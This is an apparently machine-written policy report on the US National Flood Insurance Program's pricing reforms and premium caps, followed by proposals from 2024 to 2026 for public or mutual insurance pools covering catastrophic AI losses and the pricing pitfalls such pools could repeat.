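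Carter was right that another method would give different prices for some houses, but GAO found that FEMA's method generally followed the law and accepted actuarial principles. A different method could correct errors for individual properties, but it would not make flood insurance cheap in places that flood often.

### How the 18 percent cap delays the full price

New customers have paid full-risk premiums since October 2021. Premiums for most existing customers rise toward the full-risk level by no more than 18 percent a year. The table shows how a $1,000 premium would rise if the house's full-risk premium stayed at $3,000.

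| Yearly increase | Premium | Discount that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,180 | $1,820 |
| 2nd | $1,392 | $1,608 |
| 3rd | $1,643 | $1,357 |
| 4th | $1,939 | $1,061 |
| 5th | $2,288 | $712 |
| 6th | $2,700 | $300 |
| 7th | $3,000 | $0 |

The owner reaches the full price with the seventh increase, after receiving about $6,860 in discounts. If repair costs and flood risk raise the full price by 3 percent a year, the owner needs nine increases to reach it. Someone buying a first policy on an identical house next door pays $3,000 from the start.

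GAO estimated in 2023 that 95 percent of the program's policies would reach full-risk premiums by 2037 and virtually all by 2049. It also estimated how other caps would change the expected shortfall of about $27 billion. A cap of 9 percent, which bills in Congress had proposed, would lengthen the transition from 15 years to 34 and raise the shortfall to $69 billion. A cap of 25 percent would shorten the transition to 11 years and cut the shortfall to $18 billion.

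If 6 percent of the discounted customers left each year, the shortfall would also be smaller, at $19 billion. But disaster aid for people who go without insurance could offset that saving after the next flood.

The caps on premium increases don't depend on income, so a rich owner whose policy is very underpriced can get a larger discount than a poor owner. The caps also make it harder for private insurers to compete, because a customer who leaves the NFIP for a private policy and later returns loses the discount.

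GAO found that some customers now also pay too much. A full-risk premium already includes an allowance for catastrophes, but FEMA adds 18 percent for the reserve fund, which also pays for catastrophes. The owner of a second home with a full-risk premium of $2,000 pays an extra $360 for the reserve fund, a $250 surcharge from the 2014 Act, and a $47 fee for running the program.

The discount for communities that do more than the minimum to prevent flood damage is also poorly matched to risk. It ranges from 5 to 45 percent, and communities can earn it through 19 kinds of activity, such as publishing flood information or improving drainage. GAO found that only four of these activities reduce the likely damage to buildings the program already insures. The other 15 may be worthwhile, but charging people in other towns for the discounts they earn makes premiums less accurate.

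### Who dropped coverage as premiums rose

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, tested whether the new prices drove customers away. For each zip code, they compared the median premium in September 2022 with the median full-risk premium, then sorted the zip codes into four equal groups by expected increase.

Every zip code had the new pricing, so the researchers used the group with expected increases of no more than 8 percent for comparison. They compared changes in the number of residential policies from before to after the reform, adjusting for events that affected a whole county in a given month, such as a flood. The table shows the difference from the comparison group by October 2024.

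| Expected increase to reach the full price | Change in new policies | Change in existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% |
| More than 94% | −39% | −13% |

New customers face the full price immediately, which probably explains why their numbers fell more. That decline seemed to level off after two or three years. The number of existing policies was still falling, and many of those customers still faced several price increases.

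The number of policies fell more in poorer places. In the zip codes with the lowest incomes and the largest expected premium increases, new policies fell by 60 percent and existing ones by 17 percent. In the richest zip codes with similarly large increases, they fell by 32 and 10 percent. The incomes are area averages, so they don't show exactly which households left the program.

The study has some weaknesses. Its comparison group also had small price increases, and the researchers had to assume that new customers faced about the same full-risk premiums as existing ones in their zip code. Gourevitch and Kousky work for the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy organization. But the study passed peer review, and the losses grew steadily with the size of the price increase, as expected if the increases caused them.

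Some customers may have moved to private insurers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the NFIP lost 224,000 residential policies while private companies gained 75,000. Even if all the new private policies had replaced NFIP policies, they would account for only a third of the loss. Other customers may have sold their homes. Gourevitch and colleagues cite earlier research that linked home sales to about a third of non-renewals after price increases, but it also found that the new owners were often less likely to buy insurance.

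The program also shrank for reasons other than price. According to GAO, the number of NFIP policies fell from 5.11 million at the start of 2019 to 4.77 million at the end of 2022, and about half of that drop came before Risk Rating 2.0. Premiums were already rising then, though more slowly for many customers than they did afterward.

Higher premiums can improve the program's finances even if some customers leave. In a conference poster, Lee, a doctoral candidate at Temple University, estimated that a 10 percent increase in premiums reduces demand for flood insurance by 2 percent. If the program has 100 customers paying $1,000 each, raises the price by 40 percent and loses 13 of them, it collects $121,800 instead of $100,000 and has fewer houses to insure. Departures also do less harm under accurate prices than under average rates, because the premium the program loses roughly matches the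 risk it no longer covers.

The cost of lost coverage falls mostly on uninsured families and on whoever helps them after a flood. Gourevitch and colleagues report that only 48 percent of households in the mapped high-risk zones and 2.2 percent elsewhere had flood insurance in 2019. They found no clear difference between these areas in how many people left the program after the reform. The legal duty to insure in the high-risk zones therefore did little to keep people in the program, perhaps because lenders enforce it unevenly or because more owners have no mortgage that requires it.

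Properties at severe risk still outnumber federal flood policies by more than three to one, according to Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026), and the gap is widest in poorer inland communities that FEMA's maps miss. Owners there often aren't legally required to buy flood insurance and may not know they are in danger. In an October 2026 report, GAO recommended that Congress require more at-risk homes to have flood insurance, according to Walton (2026) in *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*.

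### Help based on income

Such a requirement would hurt people who cannot afford the premium. GAO and Gourevitch and colleagues favor income-based aid funded by general taxes, so that premiums can reflect the real risk.

In 2023, GAO estimated the cost of two designs for income-based help with premiums. The first would pay any part of the premium above 1 or 2 percent of household income for people whose income was below a set level for their area. It would cost $585 million to $2 billion in the first year and help 470,000 to 1.6 million policyholders, depending on the limits. The second would pay 40 to 80 percent of the premium, with the largest share for the poorest households, at a cost of about $1.3 billion, and would help about 1.5 million policyholders.

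By comparison, the existing discounts would cost $3.9 billion that year. The earlier figure of $2.7 billion leaves out the share of premiums that private companies keep for selling and servicing policies.

A family that earns $40,000 in an area where the median income is $80,000 currently pays $1,180, after the first increase, to insure the house in the earlier table. If aid covered the premium above 1 percent of income, the family would pay $400 and the government $2,600. Under the second design, the family would pay $600. A household earning $300,000 in an identical house now gets the same $1,820 discount, but it would pay the full $3,000 under either design.

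GAO's comparison may somewhat overstate the savings. Its aid estimates cover only current customers in single-family homes, while the present discounts also go to many other properties. Extending the aid to uninsured families would help more of the people who need it but cost more. However, GAO may also have overestimated how many customers would qualify, and therefore the cost of aid, because it used the typical income in each neighborhood and flood insurance customers tend to earn more than their neighbors.

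Aid could also weaken a family's reason to protect its home, since the government would receive much of the saving from a lower premium. GAO suggests combining the aid with money for protective work, or requiring such work in return. Gourevitch and colleagues found no research showing that premium aid for poor households creates moral hazard, but they say the question needs more study.

The larger obstacle is probably political. GAO assumed that full-risk premiums would begin as soon as the aid did. Families with incomes just above the limit for aid would lose their discounts at once, much as buyers of older homes did in 2013. Congress could phase out their discounts, but some of the hidden shortfall would then continue.

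In May 2022, the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, sent Congress 17 proposed reforms, including aid for households earning up to 120 percent of their area's median income. It also asked Congress to pay the program each year for the remaining discounts, which would have revived the open payments planned in 1968.

### Renewing the program a few months at a time

The 2012 Act renewed the program for five years, until September 30, 2017. Since then Congress has kept it going through short extensions. The Congressional Research Service listed 34 by December 2025, including one in March 2022 that added only four days. Hemenway reports 36 by October 2026.

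An expiry date gives Congress a regular chance to review the program, and in 2012 Congress included new pricing rules in a long renewal. But short extensions usually pass in urgent spending bills, when members have little time to argue about flood premiums. They also let members avoid a vote that would anger either coastal homeowners or people worried about the debt. Meanwhile, the 2014 caps stay in force.

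When the program's authority lapses, FEMA cannot sell new policies or renew old ones, which can stop home sales in places where lenders require flood insurance. The program lapsed four times in 2010 and 2011. During the June 2010 lapse, an estimated 1,400 home sales a day fell through or were delayed. The largest private company selling NFIP policies left the program the next year, reportedly because of the work that short renewals and lapses created.

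The program lapsed for a few days in January 2018 and for several hours in February 2018 and March 2024. It lapsed again for 43 days when the federal government shut down on October 1, 2025. Some lenders stopped requiring flood insurance so that home sales could go ahead, but early reports suggested that the lapse still hurt the housing market in states such as Florida. The law that ended the shutdown renewed the program retroactively, but only until January 30, 2026. Congress renewed it again in February.

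On September 1, 2026, the House passed another stopgap spending bill, as Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reported. The bill extended the program's authority through December 11, according to the National Association of Home Builders' notice *National Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026).

In 2026, a task force that President Trump set up to examine FEMA recommended that the agency revise its flood maps and rating methods and encourage private companies to take over some of its policies. Trade groups for insurers, real estate agents and mortgage lenders have asked Congress to renew the program for a long term and reform it. A longer renewal would give the housing market some certainty, but the program's finances would depend on what Congress did about the caps on annual premium increases. Under a 9 percent cap, the owner paying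 $1,000 for $3,000 of risk would take 13 years to reach the full price instead of seven.

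## 2024 to 2026: proposals for a public pool to cover AI losses

Private insurers had been out of the flood market for about 40 years when Congress created the NFIP. The market for AI losses is at an earlier stage. Some insurers are withdrawing, and most have not yet taken a position. The United States has no public pool or backstop for AI losses, but since 2024 several authors have proposed one, mainly for disasters too large for private insurers to cover.

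### What insurers covered in 2026

In September 2026 the RAND Corporation, a research organization, published a study of the policy wording that insurers file with US state regulators. It found that some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but the largest group has policies that do neither (summarized in Hinton 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

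A liability policy that doesn't mention AI can hurt both the insurer and the policyholder. If a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient sues, an old policy might pay because it doesn't exclude AI. But the insurer never charged for that risk and may dispute the claim. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, is unpriced in this way.

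Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI. In January 2026 a company that writes standard policy wording for the industry introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. More than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions that year, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. By April, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of the requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, though. The insurer AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted the standard ones.

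A few specialists sell policies written for AI, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The largest AI developers need far more. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

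That settlement shows how small the limits are, but it is little evidence about catastrophes. RAND found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. A pool for disasters would not cover most of those cases.

In the October 2026 filing for its initial public offering, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But Kevin Kalinich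 of the insurance broker Aon has also said the industry lacks the capacity to insure the leading developers.

The main reason is that AI losses can be correlated. More than 80 percent of business uses of AI depend on models from three companies, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 AI policies that each pay up to $25 million. A mistake by one customer would cost it at most $25 million, but a fault in a shared model that harmed every customer at once could cost it $25 billion.

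### The nuclear and terrorism programs

Most of the proposals borrow from two federal programs. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant operator carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a second layer, and the federal government backs both layers. CSIS explains that Congress passed the act because private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own.

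After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) made the government a reinsurer for terrorism losses. It covers only attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies, and insurers keep part of the loss. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a useful later addition, in which the Treasury invents a detailed attack each year and asks insurers how much it would cost them. This gives officials loss estimates for disasters that have never happened, which the NFIP lacked when it based its prices on past losses.

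Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the government set the fee for its nuclear cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount. An operator who trained staff better or installed safer equipment still paid the same fee, much as owners of older houses once paid the NFIP a flat rate regardless of their flood risk. Trout and colleagues warn that the terrorism program works in practice as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

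Trout does not mention the NFIP in the 2024 proposal. CSIS bases the case for a backstop on the nuclear and terrorism programs and on Pool Re, a British pool for terrorism losses. In a 2025 article on insuring AI developers, Trout discusses charity hazard, the problem that disaster aid creates for flood insurance. Trout also writes there that the prospect of a government bailout can make a company less careful, because a bailout limits what the company could lose.

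### A fee for each training run

Under the 2024 proposal, a developer would pay the government a fee each time it trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for gains in efficiency. In return, the government would pay the damages the developer owed if AI caused a disaster too large to insure privately. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part, so the safest companies could not opt out and leave the riskiest ones in the pool.

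Trout argues that the government already carries much of this risk, because it could not credibly refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry after a disaster. Charging in advance would recover some of the cost. The Senate committee gave a similar reason in 1967 for selling discounted insurance to people on floodplains.

To set the fee, a government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and experts would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. The proposal does not suggest any amounts, but suppose, as an illustration, that the experts thought a training run had a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a disaster that cost $200 billion. The expected loss, and so the fee, would be $10 million. If the experts halved their estimate of the chance because of new safety measures, the fee would drop to $5 million.

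The experts would include the developers, who know the most about their own models but would save money by playing down the danger. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. They then earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In simplified form, the score for an answer is:

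score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30 percent of respondents choose an answer and the group predicted 15 percent, the score is ln(2), or about 0.69. If the group predicted 60 percent, the score is about −0.69. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more popular than other people do. The method relies on this, because each respondent should then expect their real opinion to be more common than the group predicted.

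A reward for honesty may be too small to matter to a company that could save millions by lying. Trout suggests much larger rewards, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and developers that colluded would face heavy fines. Trials of the method have broadly matched the theory, but Trout says it needs more testing. Honest experts can also be wrong about rare disasters, as the NFIP's officials were before 2005.

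The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many supporters. To set a project's total funding, the formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives all $4 million, the government adds nothing.

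Fees spent on research cannot also build a reserve. After a disaster, the Treasury would have to find most of the money elsewhere, as it did for the NFIP in 2005. This is less of a flaw if the fee is mainly meant to make developers more careful, and Trout compares the fee to a tax on the harm they might cause. No fund could compensate the victims of the very worst outcomes anyway.

The program would have an expiry date, rules that gradually moved the risk back to the companies, or both. Trout does not suggest a date. Under the 1968 flood plan, private insurers were also supposed to take on more of the risk over time, but the plan did not specify when.

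### A backstop in layers

The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues has 37 authors, including staff from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though they do not all endorse every claim in it. They think private insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI coverage by 2030 if the industry shares data and agrees on standards. They expect extreme events, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the collapse of critical infrastructure, to need other arrangements, which could include a government backstop.

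CSIS describes a sketch of such a scheme. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. The table shows how the scheme would divide losses of different sizes if the pool could pay $20 billion.

| Total loss | Private insurance | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
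| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

The last row matches a scenario in the July report, in which a catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that if insurers then stopped covering AI, the resulting slowdown could cost the economy several trillion dollars. They compare this to the months after September 11, when a lack of terrorism insurance held up construction. Preventing such a withdrawal could be worth more than the claims, which is a reason to set up the backstop before a disaster.

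Nuclear operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion bill in the same way, each would owe $4 billion just when investors might be pulling out of the industry. The developer that caused the disaster might be bankrupt. Collecting the money in advance would avoid this, but the developers would have to leave billions of dollars idle.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop and introduce it in stages. The first step would be a national database of AI incidents that insurers and officials could use to estimate how often losses occur and how large they are. State and federal officials would also identify which AI losses businesses cannot insure. By contrast, Congress started the flood program in 1968 without the limited trial that White's task force had requested.

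The law would also have to define which events count. CSIS recommends specifying the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. A vague definition could lead to expensive disputes. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled the dispute, which involved about $1.4 billion, in January 2024.

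A definition will be harder to write for AI than it was for nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator. A faulty AI model could cause small losses at thousands of unrelated businesses, and some of them may not realize the model was the cause.

The CSIS recommendation includes no charge for the federal layer and no end date. According to the paper, the backstop would cost nothing if a private market develops and the government never has to pay. But a guarantee has an expected cost even in years when it pays nothing. If the $100 billion disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the government's share would cost an average of $795 million a year.

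*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), an earlier proposal, also has three layers but uses the industry pool differently. The leading developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the pool would pay for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover the extreme ones. A pool that pays claims often would gather data faster than one that pays only after a disaster. However, premiums based on those ordinary claims would be a poor guide to the cost of a catastrophe.

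### A mutual owned by the developers

The main private alternative is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes one for the companies that build the most advanced models. The mutual would set safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for research. Because members would share the cost of a disaster, each would have a reason to check on the others.

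In a 2025 article, Trout explains the case for such an insurer, which would cover a few major developers, and only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies tend to exclude. Critics of insurance as regulation point out that competing insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, but a single mutual would have no rivals to undercut. It could also send engineers to inspect its members, charge the riskier ones more and refuse to cover a company that ignored its rules, whereas the NFIP has to keep insuring houses that flood repeatedly.

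Developers are unlikely to set up such a mutual unless the law requires them to insure against catastrophes. Trout would also bar them from meeting that requirement through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. A captive can set money aside, but unless it buys reinsurance, the company that caused the loss still bears it.

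Compulsory insurance from a single mutual would give its members a great deal of power over each other. If a developer needed coverage to train a model, the mutual could block the training by refusing to insure it, and the developer's competitors would have a say in that decision. A government regulator would probably have to supervise the mutual.

Changing who is liable could also encourage mutuals. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan in which the leading AI companies would share liability for a catastrophe, which would make more money available to victims. The companies might then form a mutual to protect themselves, as many of the largest US law firms have done.

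A mutual can pay only what its members and reinsurers put in. It could raise more by selling catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes as a way to cover extreme AI losses and push developers toward stricter safety standards. Bond investors would need a clear event that determines whether they lose their money. The size of a model outage is easy to measure but may not reflect the harm done, since a long outage could be harmless and a model could give dangerous advice for weeks without going offline.

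The table compares the three main designs.

| Question | Indemnity program | Layered backstop | Developers' mutual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in? | Developers that train models above a size threshold | Buyers of private insurance, then the AI industry | Its members |
| How is the price set? | From a survey of experts | Private insurers price the first layer, with no charge proposed for the federal one | The mutual assesses each member's risk |
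| Who bears the largest losses? | The government | The government | Members, until the mutual runs out of money |
| When does it end? | At an expiry date, or as companies take over the risk | No end date proposed | No end planned |

Trout, Kvist and Dattani have a commercial interest in these proposals because they work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company did not fund Trout's 2025 research. A law requiring developers to buy insurance could bring such companies business, and a backstop would limit insurers' losses. The arguments may still be right, but taxpayers would bear much of the cost if a backstop were too generous.

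### Whether private insurers will fill the gap

Some legal scholars doubt that AI needs special treatment. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover some AI losses without mentioning them, and new policies are appearing. Cyber insurance had a similarly small start and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

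CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, while businesses are adopting AI now. It also argues that a data breach usually stays within one company, whereas a faulty AI model can harm thousands. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which the same paper cites, weakens that contrast because a single flawed software update disrupted businesses around the world. Insurers kept selling cyber policies afterward.

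The comparison with cyber insurance is more convincing for everyday losses than for catastrophes. An insurer can learn what a chatbot's bad advice usually costs by paying many small claims, but it cannot learn the cost of a $100 billion disaster that way. A market built on small claims might not survive one that large. Selling more insurance would not necessarily make AI safer. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to improve their customers' security.

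Flood insurance offers some support for waiting. Private companies returned to that market once they had better models and more capital, and the NFIP's capped premiums made it harder for them to compete. A public AI pool with low prices could do the same to private AI insurers. Limiting the pool to losses above tens of billions of dollars would reduce that risk, since no private company sells that much AI coverage today.

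A backstop may also be hard to pass. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare six ways to handle a failure that spreads from one AI model to many businesses, including mutuals, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop modeled on TRIA. They find that the backstop could absorb the largest losses but carries the most moral hazard and is the least politically feasible in the near term. They expect it to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced Congress to act. Until then, they expect insurers to cap or exclude losses from such failures and companies in some industries to try captives or mutuals.

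Governments can also create public pools without a disaster. Congress passed the nuclear law because private insurers would not cover the plants, and there could be similar pressure to act if many insurers stopped covering AI. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies called for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with trials in three regions. CSIS presents this as a policy to speed up the use of AI, and a government with that aim has a reason to keep premiums low.

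## Pricing failures an AI pool would be likely to repeat

The NFIP charged too little partly because its loss record contained no catastrophe, its maps went out of date and its rates averaged unequal risks. It also held little capital against correlated losses. The proposals for AI pools contain little about these problems, so any judgment about how likely they are to recur is an inference. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, in which generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability because insurers cannot put a limit on the largest loss, don't know how often losses will occur, and know less about the risk than their customers do.

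### A loss record without a catastrophe

FEMA aimed to set premiums that would cover the average losses of past years without a catastrophe. An AI pool that did the same would charge almost nothing for disasters, because AI has not yet caused one on the scale these pools are meant to cover. Even for smaller losses, insurers lack reliable data, according to the economics website EconoFact. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that most known cases were either reported voluntarily or too visible to hide.

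An AI pool would need a very long time to build a better loss record. Suppose five developers each have a 0.25 percent chance a year of causing a $50 billion loss. The pool should collect $625 million a year to cover expected losses, but it would have a 78 percent chance of going its first 20 years without one. Anyone who judged the fees by that experience would think them far too high.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls this mistake the Lucretius problem, Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can happen that is worse than the worst thing on record. To avoid it, a pool needs a source of estimates other than the historical record. The main candidates are expert surveys, scenario exercises and catastrophe models.

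Expert judgment has worked before for a dangerous technology with a short record. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, and that a later study found this figure was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000 years. A pool that trusted the government figure would have charged a fiftieth of what the insurers' figure implied.

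AI risk is harder to judge than flood risk because AI changes faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that developers of AI agents take about eight months to go from building a system to learning from its use, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. Expert forecasts can become outdated within weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January 14, 2026 forecast of AI's "time horizon", the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March 5, after a new model reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

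Cotra's January guess now looks better than it did in March. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs Cotra, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. The comparison is rough because METR had moved to harder tasks. But a pool that surveyed Cotra in January and again in March would have received quite different answers about what AI can do, which is easier to forecast than the damage it might cause.

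The premium also depends on how a pool combines the experts' answers. Suppose half the experts put the yearly chance of a $50 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average gives a premium of about $25 million. The geometric mean, which statisticians often use for numbers that differ this much, gives $5 million.

Scenario exercises are better at estimating the cost of a disaster than its likelihood. In the terrorism program's 2026 exercise, the Treasury asked insurers to imagine that terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The scenario gave exact coordinates and assumed that the provider would restore service within a week. In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors propose a similar exercise for AI disasters. The terrorism program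 costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond.

Insurers know how to estimate the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, whether or not AI played a part. But the terrorism exercise focuses on total losses, and setting a premium also requires an estimate of how likely those losses are. One modeled attack on nuclear plants would cost more than $240 billion. The expected loss is more than $240 million a year if the annual chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, and more than $24 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

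*Dark Speculation* proposes filling this gap by having one group write scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the cost and probability of each. They would repeat the process many times to leave fewer possible disasters unimagined, though the total would still omit any that nobody had thought of. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriters to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency. The AI Frontiers essay also concedes that an AI catastrophe could be global or set off further disasters, which would make the estimates much harder than those for a bomb in one city.

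Catastrophe models, which FEMA now uses, estimate both costs and probabilities. They work for floods because engineers have equations for how water moves, but nobody has comparable equations for how often an AI model will fail or how people will misuse it. Some parts of the problem are easier, such as mapping which customers depend on which AI company and simulating an outage. Deliberate attacks are harder to model because attackers adapt. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers and forced large premium increases.

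An AI pool would be unlikely to copy FEMA's use of average past losses. It could instead use scenarios to estimate costs, surveys to estimate probabilities, and models to estimate how a failure would spread. But it could still end up with a similar result if it lowered its estimates a little after each year without a disaster.

### Ratings that go out of date

A new flood map often takes more than six years to complete, but many rivers change slowly, so an old map can still be roughly right. Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon of AI models is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, so a developer could be selling a very different product by the time it renewed a one-year policy.

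This trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A longer time horizon does not show how much a premium should rise. The measure mainly covers software tasks that a model completes half the time, while a disaster might come from a failure that happens once in a million uses. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that measuring even 99 percent reliability would require many more tasks, though it expects a similar trend at that level. A newer model may also have better safeguards. Trout and colleagues report that models have become more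 honest and less harmful on published tests, but that reliability has improved more slowly than capability. An old rating could therefore be too high or too low, but fast growth in AI use makes it more likely to be too low.

Ordinary claims data would go out of date as well. CSIS cites figures showing US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 137 percent in 2024–25. If the number of claims on a pool grew at that rate and the average cost per claim stayed the same, premiums based on last year's claims would cover only 42 percent of this year's.

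A pool could update its prices much faster than FEMA redraws flood maps. Trout's 2024 proposal would set a new fee for each large training run. But a model can become more dangerous after training, for instance when customers connect it to their bank accounts or attackers find a way around its safeguards. Trout and colleagues suggest charging according to use and paying claims only if the customer has kept up with current safety standards. Without such arrangements, prices are very likely to become outdated, and almost certain to if Congress writes the fees into law.

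### A flat fee for unequal risks

Until 2021 the NFIP charged broad groups of houses the same rate. The simplest fee for an AI pool would depend on the computing power a developer uses to train its models. Two developers that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, even if one were four times as likely to cause a disaster. The table ignores the pool's expenses.

| Developer | Yearly chance of a $50 billion loss | Fair premium | Flat fee | Gain or loss from the flat fee |
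|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.1% | $50 million | $125 million | −$75 million |
| Riskier | 0.4% | $200 million | $125 million | +$75 million |

The pool collects the right total, $250 million, as long as both developers stay. If the safer one left, the pool would collect $125 million for a risk that costs $200 million. A law could prevent this by making membership compulsory, but the safer developer would then have to subsidize its rival.

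The flat fee also removes a reason to become safer. Suppose the riskier developer could install a safeguard that reduces its chance of a disaster from 0.4 to 0.1 percent. This would save the pool $150 million a year, but the developer's fee, which is based on computing power, would not change. Even if the safeguard cost only $20 million a year, the developer would lose money by installing it. If the pool later noticed the improvement and cut the flat fee to $50 million, the developer would get half of the saving and its rival the other half, and in a pool of five developers it would get only a fifth.

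A developer without insurance might also take too few precautions, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Trout considers this one of the main reasons liability alone may not make companies careful enough. The table shows how much the riskier developer would expect to save each year by installing the safeguard if it could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt.

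| Arrangement | Yearly saving to the developer |
|---|---|
| No insurance | $60 million |
| Full cover for a flat fee | $0 |
| Flat fee, with the developer paying the first $5 billion of a loss | $15 million |
| Full cover for a fee that matches the risk | $150 million |

Whether a pool reduced or worsened moral hazard would therefore depend heavily on how it set its prices. Compared with having no insurance, this developer would have less financial reason to install the safeguard under a flat fee and more under an accurate one. Protecting their reputations would also give developers some reason to be careful under any of these arrangements.

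Like the government's fee for nuclear cover, most cyber insurance prices take little account of safety. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the prices depend on a customer's revenue and industry. Companies therefore learn that better security will not lower their premiums. Cyber insurers send long questionnaires about security, but the answers can mislead. A company might truthfully say that it requires a second login step and forget that some old accounts don't have it.

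Computing power would probably be a poor guide to safety. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar age and ability. The results varied widely between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. Copyright infringement is a much smaller problem than a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that similarly capable models can carry different risks.

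The pool also could not learn from experience which developer was riskier, because both would be almost equally likely to have a clean record. In the example, the safer developer has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the riskier one has a 96 percent chance.

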